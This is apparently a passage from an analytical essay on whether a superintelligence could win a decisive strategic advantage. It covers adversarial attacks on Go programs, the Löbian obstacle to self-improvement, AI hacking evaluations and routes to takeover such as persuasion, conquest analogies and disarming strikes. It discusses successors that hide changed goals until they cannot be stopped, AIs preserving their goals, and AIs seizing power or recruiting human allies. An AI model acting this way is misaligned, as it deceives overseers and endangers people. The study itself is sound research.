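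They also show that a perfect strategy and a winning one can be quite different. If an engine starts a rook down and would lose against perfect replies, every move loses in theory, so the theory of perfect play gives it no reason to prefer one move to another. To win, it has to choose moves that real opponents are likely to answer badly. Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. Choosing at random is as safe here as in matching pennies, but it only breaks even against an opponent who always plays rock. Always playing paper would win every round, but the opponent could then switch to scissors.

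### The Go programs that lost to weak players

In the game of Go, such a weakness let poor players beat superhuman programs. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes programs, called adversaries, that were trained to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The adversaries won more than 97% of games against a version of KataGo set to play at a superhuman level, even though they didn't play Go well. Their most successful trick was to lead KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then capture the ring, which KataGo failed to predict. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help, and the trick worked against other Go programs too.

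This is a serious objection to using ratings to measure how safe a player is from defeat. An Elo rating summarises results against past opponents, and a new kind of opponent may do much better than the rating predicts.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to fix the weakness:

- KataGo's developers added positions from the ring attack to its training games. The new version could beat the old adversary, but Tseng and colleagues trained new adversaries that beat it. One won 91% of its games with a different trick, after using 6% as much computing power as KataGo's own training.
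- The researchers put KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary looked for an attack and KataGo learned to defend against it. A fresh adversary then won 81% of its games with less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the defended program.
- They built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, and it fell for ring attacks as well.

Letting the programs search further before each move helped, but the strongest version of KataGo that Tseng and colleagues tested, from May 2024, still lost 56% of its games to one adversary when it searched about a thousand times as much as it needs for superhuman play. Their results, last revised in January 2025, left the problem unsolved and don't cover the Go programs of 2026. Greater average strength had not removed the weakness before, so there is no good reason to assume that it has since.

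The attack resembles Ann's method against Ben. The researchers trained each adversary in repeated games against a frozen copy of KataGo, which didn't learn from its defeats. They could also look up how its neural network would respond to any position. But KataGo's weakness has a different cause, because no theorem prevents a program from handling rings of stones correctly, and amateurs learn to do it easily. Tseng and colleagues suspect the weakness comes from training a program mainly against itself, so it rarely meets opponents who think differently.

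A superintelligence might have weaknesses of this kind too, since it need not be better than humans at everything. To exploit one, a weaker opponent would have to find it before the conflict was over. A country at war usually can't lose repeatedly while it learns, as the adversaries could. It would have a much better chance if it had stolen a copy of the system or the developer had published one, because it could practise against the copy in private.

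## Does incomplete self-knowledge hold back a system that improves itself?

Researchers had to expose KataGo's weakness to the ring attack, and its developers had to retrain it. A superintelligence might do this kind of work on itself, and many accounts of how it could gain a decisive advantage depend on that. In these accounts, an AI improves its own design, the improved version finds further improvements, and the system soon surpasses every rival. If a system had to understand itself completely to improve itself, a limit on self-knowledge would also limit the advantage.

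### Can a system prove that its own reasoning is sound?

Gödel's second theorem states that a consistent system of axioms strong enough to describe how programs run can't prove its own consistency. The machine *M* from the proof of his first theorem shows why. *M* goes through the theorems of a system *T* and stops if it finds the sentence *F*, "*M* never stops."

Suppose *M* stops. Then *T* proves *F*, since *M* has found a proof of it. But *T* can also prove that *M* stops, by following *M*'s run step by step, so *T* contradicts itself. So if *T* is consistent, *M* never stops, which is what *F* states. This argument is simple enough to carry out inside *T*, so *T* proves "if *T* is consistent, then *F*". If *T* also proved its own consistency, it would prove *F*. Then *M* would find a proof of *F* and stop, and *T* would be inconsistent.

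Martin Löb proved a more general result in 1955. Löb's theorem states that *T* can prove "if *T* proves *A*, then *A*" only if *T* can prove *A*. Someone who trusts *T* will find it obvious that if *T* proves Goldbach's conjecture, the conjecture is true. But *T* can prove this only if it can prove the conjecture itself.

The theorem follows from Gödel's in four steps:

1. Suppose *T* proves "if *T* proves *A*, then *A*".
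2. Add the axiom "*A* is false" to *T*, and call the result *S*. Then *S* proves that *T* does not prove *A*.
3. If *S* were inconsistent, *T* would prove *A*, because assuming that *A* is false would lead to a contradiction. This reasoning also works inside *S*, so *S* proves that *S* is consistent.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, *S* must then be inconsistent. So *T* proves *A*.

### Trusting a successor

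Suppose a system acts only when it has proved, in *T*, that the action is safe. It considers building a faster successor with the same axioms and the same rule. It can't work out everything the successor will do, or it wouldn't need the successor. It would need a general argument: the successor will act only after proving an action safe, whatever *T* proves is true, and so the action will be safe.

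Löb's theorem blocks the middle step of this argument. The system can prove "if *T* proves that this action is safe, then it is safe" only for actions that *T* already proves safe. To approve the successor in general, it would have to prove that every possible action is safe, including the dangerous ones.

This is called the Löbian obstacle. It is a bigger problem than some safe changes having no proof, because a system could do without a few of those. The obstacle hinders even an ordinary change, such as moving the same reasoning to a faster computer. Weaver (2013) points out in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* that it arises before any change, since the machine can't affirm the soundness of its present reasoning either.

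A system can approve a successor that reasons from weaker axioms, but that successor can approve only one that is weaker still. If the original system has ten levels of axioms, each justifying trust in the level below, there can be at most nine successors, and the last can't approve another.

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) showed that technical methods can avoid this obstacle, though they considered the underlying puzzles only partly solved. They called an agent "tiling" if it approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, which repeat like tiles on a floor. Weaver describes two of their constructions, in which each agent in an endless sequence can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of deductive strength.

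Other researchers have changed the logic or given up certainty. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when they allow self-reference, and offers two that don't. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents who reason with probabilities. Such an agent can act on a high probability that its successor reasons soundly, without needing a proof. They also sketch basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

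The obstacle applies to a system that requires proof and reasons in the most straightforward way. It would matter a great deal if only such a system could improve itself.

### The Gödel machine

The best-known design that does require proof is the Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber (2003) introduced in *Gödel Machines*. It starts with an ordinary program for its task, a proof searcher and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the rewards, what is known about the environment, and the machine's own initial program. The searcher looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it now would bring a higher expected reward than keeping the old one. Once it finds both, the machine switches. The new program can replace any part of the old one, including the proof searcher.

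The machine switches to a new program only after proving that switching now is better than keeping the old one, which would continue searching for something better. Schmidhuber therefore calls the switch globally optimal, given the axioms and the initial search method. He also argues that the machine can't swap its goals for easier ones, because it would first have to prove that the swap was useful by its present goals.

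A useful change might lead to destructive changes later. Schmidhuber answers that the proof that a change is useful has to cover all the later changes that it prepares for. This is very demanding. If the machine knows only that it will have proved a later change useful, it has to show that its own proofs can be trusted, and it runs into Löb's theorem. Some changes avoid this difficulty. For example, to replace a slow sorting routine, the machine may only need to prove that the new routine produces the same results sooner.

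Schmidhuber accepts that a Gödel machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove useful. He thinks this shouldn't worry us, because humans couldn't do much without a proof either. That seems wrong, since an engineer who fits a new fan and finds that the computer runs cooler has improved it without proving anything. A Gödel machine could treat such a test as evidence, because its axioms can include probabilities. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) objects that the machine's initial probabilities are arbitrary, so its proofs about the environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations. He adds that AI succeeded after researchers moved from logic to statistical learning.

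*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic gate, meaning a program that always finishes and either accepts or rejects a proposed update, can accept all genuine improvements and nothing else. A system that adopts only updates it can prove are improvements must therefore reject some genuine ones. The proof turns Turing's program *C* into a proposed update. The update runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way. A gate that tosses coins and errs at most a third of the time can't exist either, because a program could work through every possible sequence of tosses and take the majority answer, which would always be right. Keeping the gate secret makes it harder to write an update that defeats it, but doesn't make the gate correct.

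A gate that requires a proof in a sound system never accepts a bad update, but Moser and colleagues show that it misses infinitely many good ones. It could still accept infinitely many others, just as someone who collects only even numbers misses infinitely many numbers but never runs out. The theorem doesn't show that the missed improvements are large or that the accepted ones soon come to an end.

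The theorem also doesn't apply to gates that consult people, because it concerns only automatic ones. But people wouldn't necessarily do better. They make mistakes too, and a system that waited for human approval of every change might fall behind its rivals.

### Testing changes instead

In practice, developers test a new version and keep it if it works better. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a system that does this itself. It started with a simple coding agent, a Python program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The chosen agent examined the logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The new agent joined the archive if it ran and could still edit code, even if it scored lower than its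 parent.

| Test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (problems in real Python projects) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot (exercises in several programming languages) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, after switching to a newer language model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, using the best agent from the SWE-bench run | 14.2% | 28.9% |

The last two rows suggest that the agents learned something general, since they kept most of their advantage with a model or a set of problems they had not trained on. The changes were mundane, such as editing a few lines at a time instead of replacing whole files, and making several attempts and choosing the best.

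Zhang and colleagues also tried having the original agent make all the changes. Progress soon levelled off, so using improved agents to make the changes did help. When the system instead kept only its latest version, one bad change held back all later versions. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, and a rule that accepted only immediate gains would have discarded them.

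This was still far from a runaway process, because the agents could not change the language model or the rules for choosing parents, and one SWE-bench run took about two weeks. Later systems have removed some of these restrictions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley–Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how promising an agent's whole line of descendants is, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while it works. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Hyperagents, a 2026 system, can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

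AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

A share of the work is not the same as a gain in speed. If 26% of a project took no time and nothing else changed, the whole project would go only 1.35 times as fast. But AI also speeds up the work that people lead. In its August risk report, Anthropic said its AI research was significantly faster because of AI, but didn't yet believe it was twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). None of this progress required a solution to the Löbian obstacle.

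### What testing gives up

Testing can avoid the diagonal problem. If there are finitely many proposed updates and each has a fixed time limit, a program can run them all and pick one that performs better than the current version. An update written to contradict the search's result can't defeat the search, because it would have to simulate the whole search to compute that result and would run out of time first.

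But the search guarantees only a better test score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that raises the score every time while making the system worse. With ten tasks and a time limit for each, it looks like this:

| Version | Solved within the limit | Solved later | Never solved | Solved in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
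| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Each version solves one more task within the time limit but gives up on another that its predecessor would have solved after the limit. The test measures only the gain. This happens without cheating or self-referential updates. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the test with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss.

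Testing whether a successor has kept its predecessor's goals is much harder. Two systems with different goals may behave identically in every test and differ only in situations the tests left out. One such situation is having a decisive advantage, which no laboratory can safely reproduce. A successor might pursue its predecessor's goals while others can stop it and abandon them once they can't, and a longer test wouldn't reveal this.

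Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour in their agents, but warn that if tests leave out properties such as safety, repeated self-modification could widen the gap between what the system does and what people want. Anthropic is similarly worried about AI that fully automates its own development. The Decoder describes a scenario in which rare failures become more frequent and harder to understand with each generation, until people lose control.

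Even a small risk of losing the original goals adds up over many updates, so a system that cared about its goals would have reason to hesitate.

### Would it refuse to build a successor?

The usual view is that a system able to improve itself wouldn't hesitate to do so for long. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that such an AI will probably improve itself, because more intelligence makes almost any goal easier to achieve.

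The law professor Peter Salib disagrees. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), he argues that an AI would have to worry about its successor for much the same reason that people worry about AI. If it can't make sure that a more capable system shares its goals, it may create an opponent it can't control. Salib argues that changing itself would be no safer than building a separate system, because a changed AI with new goals would want to keep them and so wouldn't change back. To stop in time, the original AI might need to read goals directly from its own inner workings, which would require solving a hard research problem.

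Salib's argument depends on the order in which abilities appear. An AI that can improve itself before it understands the risk may go ahead without considering it. An AI that has already learned to pass on its goals reliably faces little risk. Reluctance therefore matters only for an AI that understands the risk but can't yet pass on its goals reliably. Salib told the Lawfare podcast that he expects runaway self-improvement to be less of a danger if the ability to see the risk comes first.

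Competition could overcome this reluctance. Suppose a successor would defeat any rival and has a 70% chance of sharing the system's goals. If nobody else is building one, the system does better by waiting. But if there is a 40% chance that a rival takes over first, waiting gives the system only a 60% chance of achieving its goals, compared with 70% if it builds the successor. The system may not have a choice, because the company that owns it can train a successor whether or not the system wants one.

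Other systems may not care whether later versions share their goals. An AI whose only goal is to finish today's task has no reason to object if tomorrow's version has a different one. If some AIs are cautious and others are indifferent, the indifferent ones will improve first, and the cautious ones will then face stronger rivals.

An AI could also improve a lot without changing its goals. It could run on faster chips, make more copies of itself or write better tools. The Darwin Gödel Machine raised its SWE-bench score from 20% to 50% while its language model stayed the same. Copies could still end up working against each other, but this kind of improvement is much less risky than training a new mind. A cautious AI might use its existing abilities to seize power before attempting anything riskier.

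Salib's argument therefore gives a reason to expect delays to self-improvement in some circumstances, but not a limit on how far it can go. Caution would slow a system that understood the danger, had no pressing rivals and had already used up the safer ways to improve. The delay could help a weaker side that needed time to catch up.

Löb's theorem rules out a straightforward proof-based system that understands itself completely and can prove, by its own standards, that all its successors will reason soundly. Testing doesn't provide that guarantee either. Large gains and a decisive advantage remain possible without it, but the system that ends up with the advantage may not share the original's goals. Perrier (2026) goes further in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, arguing that a system able to rewrite even the criteria by which it counts as the same system may have no lasting identity. Everyone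 else would still have lost, though it would be hard to say which system had won.

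## How much knowledge does a decisive advantage need?

The second premise of the finite-knowledge reply is that a decisive strategic advantage needs only finite, practically relevant knowledge. The claim that the required knowledge is finite is safer than the claim that such knowledge is enough, because a real conquest takes a limited number of decisions in a limited time, and nobody could use infinitely many facts in making them. An attacker may also need factories, allies, time or luck, and some aims require so many separate facts that even a very well-informed attacker would probably miss one.

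The knowledge needed depends on what the advantage has to achieve. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the first essay in an online series on routes to world domination, requires that the holder be able to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own, and that it plausibly be willing to do so. The holder wouldn't have to govern anyone at first, because it would pull further ahead every year. Because willingness matters, an advantage for one actor may be useless to another. For example, a terrorist group might accept a disease that killed 99% of humanity, but a democratic government would not.

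### What the routes require

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists six abilities that could make an AI powerful: improving its own intelligence, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and producing wealth. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* lists eight routes to a decisive advantage, including drone swarms, biological weapons, nanotechnology and a nuclear strike that disarms the enemy. For each route, the series covers the materials an actor would need and how long the actor would have to control the AI. A cyberweapon needs only a computer, while a nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium and a biological weapon needs a laboratory.

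The main routes differ a great deal in what they need besides knowledge:

| Route | What the attacker must know | What the attacker must also have or do |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | A way into each target network | Computing power, a connection to the target, time before the defenders react |
| New weapons | A design that works | Materials, tests, factories, forces that can use the weapon |
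| Economic growth | How to produce far more cheaply | Energy, chips, raw materials, protection against seizure |
| Persuasion | What particular people want and believe | Access to those people, and usually something to offer them |
| Disarming nuclear strike | Where every enemy weapon is | Weapons that can destroy all of them before they launch |

### Breaking into networks

Cyber operations come closest to needing knowledge alone, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how well AI can carry them out. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports results on Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network the institute has built. AISI had deliberately left a weak route for models to find in its earlier networks, but it left none in this one, so a model had to discover its own way in.

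The institute spent five months building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
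| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The two Astra models started without the knowledge they needed and gained it by forming hypotheses about the network, running experiments, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its networks before. The models had to find only one route through one network, and finding it cost less than hiring a consultant for a day.

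OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol only in July, so a few months of progress separated Sol, which failed every time, from models that succeeded every time. AISI notes, though, that Sol might have got in with more time or different prompts. An advantage is relative, so a sudden change like this matters more than the absolute level of skill. The best result in April had been much weaker. AISI reported then that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed an easier simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. That simulation was a 32-step attack that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours.

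Zero Energy had automated security controls but nobody watching the network and responding. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the test therefore doesn't show whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or do real damage. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login credentials. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that limit the models' public versions. The institute nonetheless regards the result as a minimum for what the models can do.

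Models' success is less complete on real products. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports on tests in which models try to find unknown flaws in actual software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

Attackers are already using AI against real organisations, mostly without new discoveries. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but that none of the weaknesses were new. The agency's head, Richard Horne, blames flaws that organisations have tolerated for too long and that attackers can now find and exploit on a huge scale. In many of these cases, the defenders could have known about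 the flaw but had not fixed it. Another NCSC official, Dave Chismon, argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). AI does help defenders find flaws, though. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

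Getting into a network is also a long way from overpowering a country, as the political scientist Alex Weisiger argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an essay for Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. He writes that no cyberattack has ever disabled an enemy's whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had every reason to use its full cyber capabilities. He adds that an AI has no reliable way to reach systems with no outside connection.

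Weisiger wrote a year before the Zero Energy results, and his point about isolated systems needs qualifying. The Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges that had no internet connection, probably after someone carried it in on a USB drive. But an AI that knew exactly how to sabotage the centrifuges would still have needed a person, a delivery or a careless contractor to reach them.

However, an AI might use a break-in to steal money, computing power or a copy of a rival's model, and then use those to pursue a more demanding route.

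### Building weapons and growing rich

Physicists understood the basic principle of the atomic bomb years before anyone built one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) reports that the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of US GDP. Most of the money went into plants to enrich uranium and produce plutonium. A superintelligence could design a weapon faster and perhaps replace many experiments with simulations, but it would still need people or machines to build the plants.

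The years after 1945 show that a country can be the only one with a powerful weapon and still not dominate the world. A reader of Grace's summary suggested that the United States could have done so if it had attacked Soviet cities at once and kept making bombs. Another reader replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few more cities wouldn't have crippled it. Nobody can settle this, but the second view seems more plausible for 1945, when the Americans had very few bombs and only slow aircraft to deliver them.

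By the early 1950s the United States had many more bombs and better bombers than the Soviet Union, and some American officers argued for a preventive war. President Eisenhower refused because it would kill so many people. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* quotes him as saying, "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." The Americans knew how to make the weapon and had the factories, but their leaders would not use it for a preventive war. Spies had also helped the Soviet Union build its own bomb by 1949. A design is easier to steal than a factory, so an advantage that rests on knowledge alone may not last.

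Economic growth needs even more physical resources. If a firm that produces one ten-thousandth as much as the rest of the world doubled its output every year while everyone else grew by 3% a year, it would take about 14 years to match the rest of the world's output. If it doubled its output every month, it would take a little over a year. Either way, its rivals, who control the armies, would probably notice. Christiano argued in the discussion under Grace's summary that governments would be more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than the firm would be to get away with taking theirs. He thought AI looked better suited to producing wealth than to war, which needs large investments in people and equipment.

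Christiano saw one faster way for a small company to become dominant. If AI research suddenly became far more valuable than everything else, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90% of them because what it already owned would be worth so much more. He considered this unlikely, and even less likely if people expected it.

Hendrycks and his co-authors expect something similar for countries, though more gradually. If AI agents can replace skilled workers, a country's power will depend on how good its AI is and how many chips it has to run it. A country with a slightly worse model but three times as many chips could do more work. Better knowledge would help it use chips efficiently or design new ones, but making them would still take factories, specialised machines and electricity.

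### How small forces have conquered large states

One objection to this emphasis on resources is that some conquerors in history had very few. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo argues against a model of military takeover that he considers simplistic, in which a would-be world conqueror needs more power than the rest of the world combined.

His counterexamples come from the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with fewer than 200 men. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, seized key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal within a few years.

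Kokotajlo thinks these men succeeded because they had better technology and better political judgement than their enemies. Neither lead was large, in his view, so an AI might not need a large one either. The men knew how to find allies, when they could break a promise and what capturing a ruler would achieve. They had also learned from experience, since the Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands and Pizarro followed much the same plan as Cortés. To show that technology was not enough, Kokotajlo imagines Cortés giving all his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them and going home. He doubts they would have taken over Mexico, even though they would have known the country far better than the Spanish did.

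In the same discussion under Grace's summary, readers offered other explanations: European diseases, to which the invaders were largely immune, and the many local people who joined the Spanish. Native allies made up the great majority of Cortés's army. Kokotajlo answered that an AI would have human allies too. Its takeover might look like a war between human factions in which one side takes the AI's advice, and the AI might turn out to be in charge when the war ended.

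He replies that disease played no part in Albuquerque's conquests. He also argues that an epidemic that killed 90% of a population would reduce its power by about 90%, so a force that overcame an empire 10,000 times its size would still have overcome one 1,000 times its size. The second argument is weak, because an epidemic that kills most of an army's officers, or starts a fight over who should succeed a dead ruler, may reduce an empire's power by far more than 90%. The Incas were just coming out of a civil war over succession when Pizarro arrived. Albuquerque is the better example, but his ships let him choose where to fight, and he took ports rather than whole empires.

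These cases partly support the premise and partly count against it. The conquerors' knowledge was limited but still useful. In a few months of travel and talk through interpreters, Cortés learned which peoples resented the Aztecs, and that brought him soldiers he could never have shipped from Spain. A planner who lacks resources can sometimes direct other people's. But Cortés also had steel, horses and an immunity to smallpox. The immunity helped him although it was not knowledge, since nobody at the time understood what caused the disease.

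Robert Clive's victory at Plassey in 1757 is a later example of the same method. Clive led the East India Company's small army against the ruler of Bengal, and won largely because he had secretly persuaded Mir Jafar, a commander on the other side, to hold back his troops in exchange for the throne. Weisiger doubts that any message could persuade people to act against their core interests, and expects that people who suspected AI propaganda would resist more stubbornly. Mir Jafar, however, stood to gain from betraying his ruler. An AI trying to turn an official or an engineer would likewise need to find one with something to gain, and be able to offer it.

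The method works best against people who have not seen it before. The Inca emperor did not expect a small group of visitors to kidnap him. Japan in the 1850s was also far behind the Western powers in technology, but its leaders knew what Western navies had done to China. They modernised the country and kept its independence. Governments today have at least heard the warnings about AI, but they may not recognise a particular attempt in time.

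### Aims that allow no omissions

The hardest case for the idea that a decisive advantage needs only a modest amount of knowledge is a strike meant to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear forces at once. Cortés did not need every people in Mexico to join him, but a country attempting such a strike would need to hit every weapon, because any it missed could destroy a city.

Suppose the enemy has 14 hidden launchers, and the attacker finds and destroys each one with probability *p*. If the outcomes are independent, meaning that success or failure against one launcher doesn't change the chances against another, the attacker destroys all 14 with probability *p*¹⁴:

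| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 14 | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 99% | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 99.9% | 0.986 | 0.014 |

An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each of 14 launchers has an 87% chance of destroying them all. To be 99% sure of destroying them all, the attacker would need a 99.93% chance against each. The enemy can make this harder by building more launchers. With 28 launchers and a 99% chance against each, the chance of destroying them all drops to 75%.

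An attacker would also find it very hard to know that its chance of success against each launcher was as high as 99%. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, but a model that succeeded only 78% of the time would still have about a one in 20 chance of doing the same. At 78% per target, the chance of 14 successes in a row is about 3%. To support a success rate of 99% as strongly as 12 successes support 78%, a tester would need 299 successes without a failure, and nobody can rehearse a surprise attack on a real enemy's nuclear forces even once.

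Yet the attacker is missing very little information. If each launcher is a submarine somewhere in 10 million square kilometres of ocean, specifying the right square kilometre takes about 23 bits. The positions of all 14 take about 330 bits, or roughly 40 typed characters. These are ordinary facts, and they are difficult to learn because the enemy works hard to hide them and changes them every hour, not because of Cantor's theorem.

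### Shared weaknesses

The figure of 0.49 assumes that each launcher's survival is independent of the others', but real weapons often share weaknesses. Suppose all 14 launchers use the same radio equipment, and the attacker believes it has found a way to trace the signals. There is a 90% chance that the method works. If it does, the attacker has a 99.9% chance of destroying each launcher. If it doesn't, the chance for each launcher is 50%.

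Each launcher then has about a 95% chance of being destroyed, as in the first row of the table. But the chance of destroying all 14 is 0.89 instead of 0.49, because the attacker has to be right about one thing instead of 14. In general, if there are *n* targets and each has a chance *p* of being destroyed, the chance of destroying all of them lies between 1 − *n*(1 − *p*) and *p*. (If the first number is negative, the lower limit is zero.) For 14 launchers, the chance can be from 0.30 to 0.95 when *p* is 95%, and from 0.86 to 0.99 when *p* is 99%.

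A superintelligence would be especially dangerous if it could find such weaknesses, because one discovery would replace many separate ones. But relying on a shared weakness also means that one mistake can affect every target. In the example, if the tracing method fails, about seven launchers survive, and the attacker may not learn this until those launchers fire. The defender might even have planted the signals as decoys.

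Nuclear powers try to avoid having a single weakness that affects all their forces. The United States and Russia keep missiles in silos, in submarines and on aircraft, so that a new way of finding submarines would leave the other two unaffected. British prime ministers write sealed letters that tell submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Without some such arrangement, an attacker could disarm the whole force by killing a few people.

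The odds are reversed when an attacker needs only one success, because the defenders then have to stop every attempt. Suppose an attacker tries to break into 14 companies, any one of which would give it what it wants, and has a 5% chance against each. If the attempts are independent, it has a 51% chance of getting into at least one. With a 20% chance against each, that rises to 96%. Stealing a copy of an AI model, bribing one guard and finding one unprotected bank account all take a single success, and none of them requires anything close to complete knowledge.

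Under the strict definition of a decisive advantage, the leader faces the attacker's difficulty again. To stop everyone else from developing stronger technology, it has to keep finding every serious rival project, including the hidden ones. This would be manageable if a rival project needed a data centre as large as a factory, but much harder, more like finding submarines, if a few racks of chips were enough.

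### Does AI threaten nuclear deterrence?

Nuclear powers avoid attacking each other partly because each expects the other to retaliate. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* lists the assumptions behind this expectation: the victim's leaders are able and willing to strike back, enough of their weapons survive, and the retaliation does damage the attacker cares about. To gain a decisive advantage over a nuclear power by force, an attacker has to make at least one of these assumptions false.

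Hendrycks and his co-authors name several technologies that might remove a rival's nuclear deterrent. Better sensors could make the ocean "transparent" and reveal submarines. AI might also locate every mobile launcher on land, or enable a missile defence that stops any missiles left after a first strike. They use the term "strategic monopoly" for an advantage that removes a rival's deterrent, and "subnuclear dominance" for one that leaves it in place, such as the ability to wreck a country's infrastructure by cyberattack.

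Weisiger finds it almost impossible to imagine rational leaders attempting a disarming strike. He argues that hiding nuclear weapons is easier than finding them, that launching them is easier than defending against them, and that a single one that gets through could do intolerable damage. Missile defence would have to stop every warhead, just as a disarming strike would have to destroy every weapon. A system with a 99% chance of stopping each of 200 warheads would have only a 13% chance of stopping them all, if the interceptions were independent.

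The two sides are partly discussing different systems. Weisiger discusses artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that matches people across most tasks, and he assumes that much of today's balance between hiding and finding will remain. Hendrycks and his co-authors discuss a superintelligence that speeds up all military innovation, so it could change that balance. But even with a new method for detecting submarines, an attacker would have to place sensors across whole oceans to find them, and an enemy who saw this happening could respond before all the sensors worked. Weisiger's conclusion seems right for any force that looks like today's, but it is much less secure against a country that has had years of undisturbed superintelligent research and manufacturing.

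The knowledge needed also depends on how much risk the attacker will accept. A human leader would probably find a 13% chance of losing several cities far too high. A reader commenting on Grace's summary pointed out that an AI might not be averse to risk, and might take even a 50% chance of ruling the world when the alternative was destruction. An AI that cared nothing for human life would be harder to deter by threatening cities. But it would still need power stations, chip factories and data centres, and a retaliatory strike could destroy those too.

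If deterrence holds, a superintelligence might give its owner dominance below the nuclear level but not a decisive advantage in the strict sense. A nuclear-armed state that regarded its own AI programme as vital could refuse to shut it down and threaten war if anyone tried to force it to. The superintelligence's owner would then need that state's consent to end the programme, perhaps through a treaty.

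Rivals could also act earlier. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect states to sabotage any project that seems close to giving another state control over them, first through cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing data centres. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". A project that knew more than all its rivals could still lose its computers to an ordinary missile. To prevent this, it would have to keep its progress secret, spread its computers over many sites or finish before anyone reacted.

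### How quickly could anyone use the advantage?

Weisiger argues that in conventional war, too, even a perfect intelligence will lose a good part of the time against opponents who avoid being predictable. In 1940 Germany defeated France by sending its main force through the Ardennes while the Allies moved troops into the Low Countries. If the French and British had understood the plan sooner, they could have cut off the attacking army. An AI might have identified Germany's plan as the best one available, but it would still have been a gamble.

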